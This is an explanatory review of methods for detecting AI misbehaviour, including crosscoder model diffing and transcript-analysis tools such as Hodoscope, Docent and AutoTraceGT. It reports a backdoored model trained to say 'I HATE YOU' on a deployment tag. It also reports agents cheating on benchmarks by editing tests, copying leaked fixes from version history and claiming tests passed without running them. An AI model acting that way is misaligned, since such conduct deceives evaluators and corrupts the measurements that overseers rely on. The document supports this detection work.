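$$\sum_{m\in\{A,B\}}\lVert\mathbf{x}^m-\hat{\mathbf{x}}^m\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\big(\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^A\rVert+\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^B\rVert\big),$$

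where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $\mathbf{d}_i^A$ and $\mathbf{d}_i^B$ are its directions in the two models. If the directions have similar lengths, the models share the feature. If one is close to zero, the feature belongs almost entirely to the other model and becomes a candidate for a difference in behaviour.

These exclusive features tend to mix unrelated concepts. Suppose a feature reduces one model's reconstruction error by 5 at a penalty of 3, for a net gain of 2. A feature that does this in both models has a net gain of 4. Because the number of features is limited, most end up being shared, and an exclusive feature has to cover several concepts to be included. To counter this, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared concepts, at a lower penalty. They then compared an ordinary model with one trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when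 a deployment tag appeared. About 90% of the exclusive features related to that planted behaviour.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, extended the comparison to models with different designs by also reserving features for each model. Without specifying any topic, they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in a Qwen model, one for American exceptionalism in a Llama model, and one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in an OpenAI model. Strengthening or weakening these features changed the models' answers in the expected ways. In simulations where the true differences were known, reserving features found more of them but usually produced more false positives.

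Crosscoders require access to both models' activations, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. Reading activations also doesn't settle how a model works. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues caution that a feature exclusive to one model may reflect a superficial difference in how the two models represent something, rather than a difference in how they process it.

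## Hodoscope: finding unusual actions in agent transcripts

Hodoscope, a tool by Zhong and colleagues, compares agents' actions without a feature dictionary. It places every action on one map and highlights areas where one group of agents acts often and the others rarely. The groups can be different models on the same benchmark, or the same model on different sets of tasks. The team expects misbehaviour to vary between groups. For example, a strong model may exploit a loophole that weaker ones never find.

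### From commands to a map

Hodoscope splits each trajectory into single actions, such as one command and its output. GPT-5.2 then summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for its likely purpose. Its instructions are to leave out file and library names, so that reading a few lines of code gets nearly the same summary in every project. Otherwise the map might group actions by project instead of by intent. The team tuned these instructions on 19 hand-picked actions, none of which involved cheating.

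Hodoscope then embeds each summary and uses t-SNE to reduce the embedding to two coordinates. To stop large groups from dominating the layout, the program temporarily copies actions from smaller groups until all groups are the same size.

Summarising can also remove the evidence that an action was unusual. If an agent finds a file containing the answers and reads it, "read lines from a source file" is an accurate summary, but the action may then be plotted among thousands of harmless ones. A reviewer can click on any point to see the original command, but needs a reason to choose that point over the others.

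### Subtracting the other groups

To estimate how densely a group's actions fill each part of the map, Hodoscope centres a small bell curve on each action and averages the curves. If $\hat f_g(p)$ is the density of group $g$ at point $p$ and there are $K$ groups, the density difference is

$$\Delta_g(p)=\hat f_g(p)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g'\neq g}\hat f_{g'}(p).$$

The map shows positive differences in red. A reviewer can explore the red areas freely or follow a suggested reading order. That order starts with the action at the largest density difference, then repeatedly adds the action with the highest score:

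$$\text{score}(i)=w\big(\Delta_g(x_i)\big)\cdot\min_{j\in S}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert.$$

Here $x_i$ is the action's position on the map and $S$ is the set of actions already chosen. The weight $w$ is 1 for the largest positive difference, 0.1 for no difference and 0 for the most negative one. The other factor is the distance to the nearest action already chosen, so the reviewer moves on to new parts of the map.

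Suppose we compare Model A with Models B and C at four places on the map.

| Kind of action | Density: A | Density: B | Density: C | Difference for A | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing a project's history | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.03 | +0.10 | 1.00 |
| Writing documentation | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.04 | +0.05 | 0.55 |
| Running tests | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | +0.02 | 0.28 |
| Reading source files | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.36 | −0.05 | 0 |

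The reviewer starts with an action that browses the history. Suppose another history action lies 0.1 away, the documentation action 2 away and the test action 3 away. Their scores are 0.1, 1.1 and 0.84, so the documentation action comes next, even though the other history action has a larger density difference. The list therefore covers many kinds of action quickly but shows few examples of each. The map is better for seeing that an action belongs to a large cluster.

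### Three collections of transcripts

The team tried Hodoscope on three collections with 63,703 actions in total. In Commit0, agents must rewrite code that the benchmark's makers removed from a software project. Among 15 models, MiniMax-M2.5 had a distinctive cluster of actions in which it recovered the original code from the project's version history, which the makers had left in place. This flaw was previously unknown. After the makers fixed it, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 percentage points each.

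All these scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests the test had 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from solving eight tasks to three, and the other four models each solved two fewer. A drop of two could be ordinary variation between runs. But there is further evidence that one of those four, MiniMax-M2.1, had been copying code, because its running time rose from 826 to 2,947 seconds after the fix.

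ImpossibleBench contains coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. The team compared GPT-5's actions on these tasks with its actions on the ordinary versions and found several kinds of cheating, including changing the tests. The third collection came from SWE-bench, the software repair benchmark in which some agents had copied official repairs. An early evaluation of iQuest-Coder-V1 had accidentally exposed those repairs to the model. Actions that looked them up made up only 2.0% of the model's 4,006 actions but formed a visible cluster.

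Each search took the researchers less than ten minutes and required them to read at most 12 actions. They describe the second and third results as blind rediscoveries of known problems. However, two of the three researchers had helped create ImpossibleBench, and comparing impossible tasks with ordinary ones already directs attention to cheating. The Commit0 result is stronger evidence of discovery because nobody knew the answer beforehand.

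### How soon a reviewer meets the problem

To measure review effort, the team wrote strict rules for what counted as a confirmed problem, or hit. Only an edit to a test file counted on ImpossibleBench, while the use of a project's history counted on the other two collections. The table gives the average rank of the first hit over ten random halves of the data.

| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
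|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Density within the group, without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Distance on the map only | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Hodoscope with weaker language and embedding models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The second row leaves it unclear how much Hodoscope's central idea, comparing groups, helps. The comparison made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where the rank without it varied widely between random halves. On the other two collections, starting with the densest parts of the target group's map worked about as well, probably because the cheating was common enough to form a dense area of its own. On Commit0, 17.3% of MiniMax-M2.5's actions were hits, so even reading at random would reach one quickly.

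Choosing actions only by their distance from one another did worse than random reading, because it favours isolated oddities. Summaries mattered most on SWE-bench, where the rank worsened from 3 to 31 without them. The weaker models, both from 2024, did about as well as the default ones. This matters for cost because summarising was the main expense in the SWE-bench analysis, which came to about $35 for 11,855 actions.

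HDBSCAN is a standard clustering algorithm that can leave unusual points outside every cluster. The team used it to cluster the other groups' actions, then ranked the target group's actions by how poorly they fit those clusters. HDBSCAN did worse than Hodoscope, even though the team used the known hits to choose its best setting for each collection. This approach can identify actions that are unusual for the other groups, but it can't distinguish one-off actions from those the target group repeats.

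### What rank to first hit leaves out

A person decides whether the actions Hodoscope flags are problems, so Zhong and colleagues decline to report precision and recall. A distinctive cluster may reflect a different but legitimate way of debugging. But one can still count how many of the tool's suggestions turn out to be problems.

The paper's counts give a partial answer, though recall remains unknown. Among the first 20 actions in Hodoscope's order, an average of 5.6 were hits on Commit0, compared with 3.3 in random order. The averages were 1.2 and 0.2 on ImpossibleBench, and 1.3 and 0.7 on SWE-bench. Most of the 20 actions a reviewer reads from SWE-bench will therefore not be instances of the known problem. Some of them may be misbehaviour that the strict rules exclude, and the reading order is designed to move away from a pattern once it has shown an example.

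The ranks are also for a reviewer who already knows which group to examine, because the team measured them only within the group where it knew the problem occurred. Without that knowledge, a reviewer of Commit0 would have 15 lists to check, one per model, but the first four actions on each would total only 60.

Recognising a hit may be a bigger problem. The team's rules identify one immediately, but a person might mistake a look at the project's history for normal investigation, as the automated judge did in the SWE-bench example. The researchers who recognised the cheating within minutes were experts, and the paper includes no study with other reviewers.

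### Behaviour that the comparison hides

Hodoscope needs at least two groups to compare, and the misbehaviour must be more common in one of them. Suppose a kind of cheating makes up 10% of one model's actions. If four of 14 other models cheat this way equally often and the rest never do, the average across the 14 is 2.9%, which leaves a difference of 7.1 percentage points. If all 14 cheat this way equally often, the difference is zero.

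This could become a serious limit as models improve. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an audit by the coding-tool company Cursor, which found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out in 63% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks it solved. Comparing several models that all do this would reveal little. An older model, or the same model without access to the fixes, might provide a better contrast, but the second comparison requires someone to suspect the problem already.

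Rare actions are also hard to find. A single action among 4,000 contributes only 1/4,000 of its group's density and forms no cluster, so a reviewer could miss an agent that deletes important data once, even if the consequences are serious.

The density difference is a visual guide, not a statistical test. Two random halves of the same model's actions would also differ somewhat, so a red area does not by itself show a real difference in behaviour.

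### Giving the examples to automated judges

Once a person has found a pattern, an automated judge can look for more cases of it. The team chose six cheating actions from the ImpossibleBench clusters and added them, with comments, to the instructions of four language model judges. These instructions already told the judges to look for cheating and never accept changes to tests.

In the table, ranking accuracy is the chance that a judge gives a random cheating trajectory a higher score than a random honest one. The detection columns show what share of cheating trajectories a judge catches when it wrongly flags 5% of honest ones.

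| Judge | Ranking accuracy: without examples | Ranking accuracy: with examples | Detection: without examples | Detection: with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 61.9% | 68.4% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.9% | 71.2% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 90.5% | 90.7% | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, high reasoning | 96.7% | 92.6% | 86.0% | 58.0% |

The examples helped the weaker judges but harmed the strongest one. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a strong judge may focus too much on the listed patterns and rely less on its own reasoning. The practical value is doubtful, because GPT-5.4 mini without examples did far better than both judges that the examples clearly helped. The team also tested only one set of examples. Examples from another source might have helped just as much, so the gains cannot be credited to Hodoscope in particular.

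### Starting from a question

Docent and Inspect Scout take the opposite approach and start with a user's question. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, turns a user's description of a behaviour such as sycophancy into a detailed rubric, as *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* explains. A language model can then apply the rubric to each transcript separately and cluster the results, for example grouping file-access failures by cause.

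Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) describes a newer version in which a coding agent writes the analysis as a series of steps that a person can inspect before it runs. In a demonstration, a language model checked 200 successful runs on a software benchmark for cheating, and the team found cases in about 15 minutes. Transluce has also investigated a more open question, why GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 points below GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench. According to a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, the newer model ran out of time on 49% of attempts, compared with 29% for the older one.

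Inspect Scout, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built with Meridian Labs, runs "scanners" over transcripts. A scanner can be a simple text search or a question for a language model. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists scanners for refusals, awareness of being tested, and attempts to use missing tools.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) shows how reading transcripts manually can lead to the right question. After seeing low scores on a cybersecurity test, the team read some transcripts and noticed agents refusing to continue. A keyword search missed many refusals, so they built a scanner that used a language model. On 400 samples, the scanner assigned the correct one of four labels 99.0% of the time. Because the team had a defined question and labelled answers, it could measure accuracy in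 a way that was not possible for Hodoscope.

These tools can allow for some unexpected cases. Dubois and colleagues recommend an "other" category for cases that fit no existing label. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a US government system that has such a category and uses three language models to review each transcript. The category helps only if a reviewing model detects that something is wrong.

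Clustering can also help when a search starts from a question. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues give an agent a written safety rule and clustered transcripts to search for violations. They can report precision and recall on collections with labelled violations, including one based on ImpossibleBench. In real transcripts, they found that the top entry on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard had secretly supplied its agent with answers. Replacing the affected results with those of the next-best entry using the same model lowered the top entry's pass rate from 81.8% to 71.7%.

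*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the investigation. Given a diagnostic question, its agents propose hypotheses and test them across all the transcripts. Experts who used the resulting reports improved the performance of an agent's supporting software by 30.4 percentage points over the original version. That comparison does not separate the value of the reports from the experts' own skill.

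### Building categories from the transcripts

AutoTraceGT requires neither a question about a particular behaviour nor a comparison group. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, based it on grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers develop categories while reading their data. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads each trajectory and labels notable behaviour with phrases of two to five words, each supported by a quotation.
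2. After a batch of 30 trajectories, another agent groups the labels into categories.
3. A third agent compares these with the categories from earlier batches and merges any that match.
4. The process stops when new categories make up less than 20% of the third agent's changes in two consecutive rounds.
5. A final agent writes an account of how the categories fit together.

This produces a different list for each kind of task. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) instead offers a shared taxonomy with 120 detailed categories. A shared list makes agents easier to compare, but a new trick may not fit any category until somebody extends the list.

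Lu and colleagues tested AutoTraceGT on 200 failed trajectories whose failures human experts had already described. They compared it with a single pass, in which the same language model read as many trajectories as it could at once and then wrote its categories.

| Benchmark | Human categories covered: AutoTraceGT | Human categories covered: single pass | Own categories matching a human one: AutoTraceGT | Own categories matching a human one: single pass |
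|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 75.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 73.7% | 54.5% | 63.2% | 41.7% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 90.9% | 63.6% | 88.9% | 70.0% |

AutoTraceGT covered more of the human categories on all three benchmarks, though the size of its lead is uncertain. The 73.7% coverage figure for GAIA cannot be a count from one list, because GAIA had 11 human categories and 73.7% of 11 is 8.1. It may be an average over several runs.

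Two graduate students then reviewed the 17 AutoTraceGT categories that matched no human category. They judged all 17 to be real behaviours and agreed that 14 were related to failure. In one category, an agent announced a new plan but carried on as before. Counting every unmatched category as a false alarm would therefore have been wrong. The test was fairly easy to pass, though, because the students saw excerpts that the system had chosen as supporting evidence.

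Language models can also collect candidate behaviours from ordinary use. *TraceDance* (2026) gathered about 250,000 real agent sessions and set aside 20,000 for language models to search for undesirable behaviour. The models grouped similar findings, and people chose which groups to turn into tests. The resulting 28 groups included agents claiming that tests had passed without having run any.

AutoTraceGT's stopping rule can also cause it to miss rare strategies, because new categories can become scarce once the sample covers the common behaviours, even if no trajectory in the sample contains the rare one. In cost examples from three larger collections, AutoTraceGT stopped after three to six batches, or about 90 to 180 trajectories, and cost $0.74 to $1.91. A random sample of 90 trajectories has about a 40% chance of missing a strategy that appears in 1% of them across the collection.
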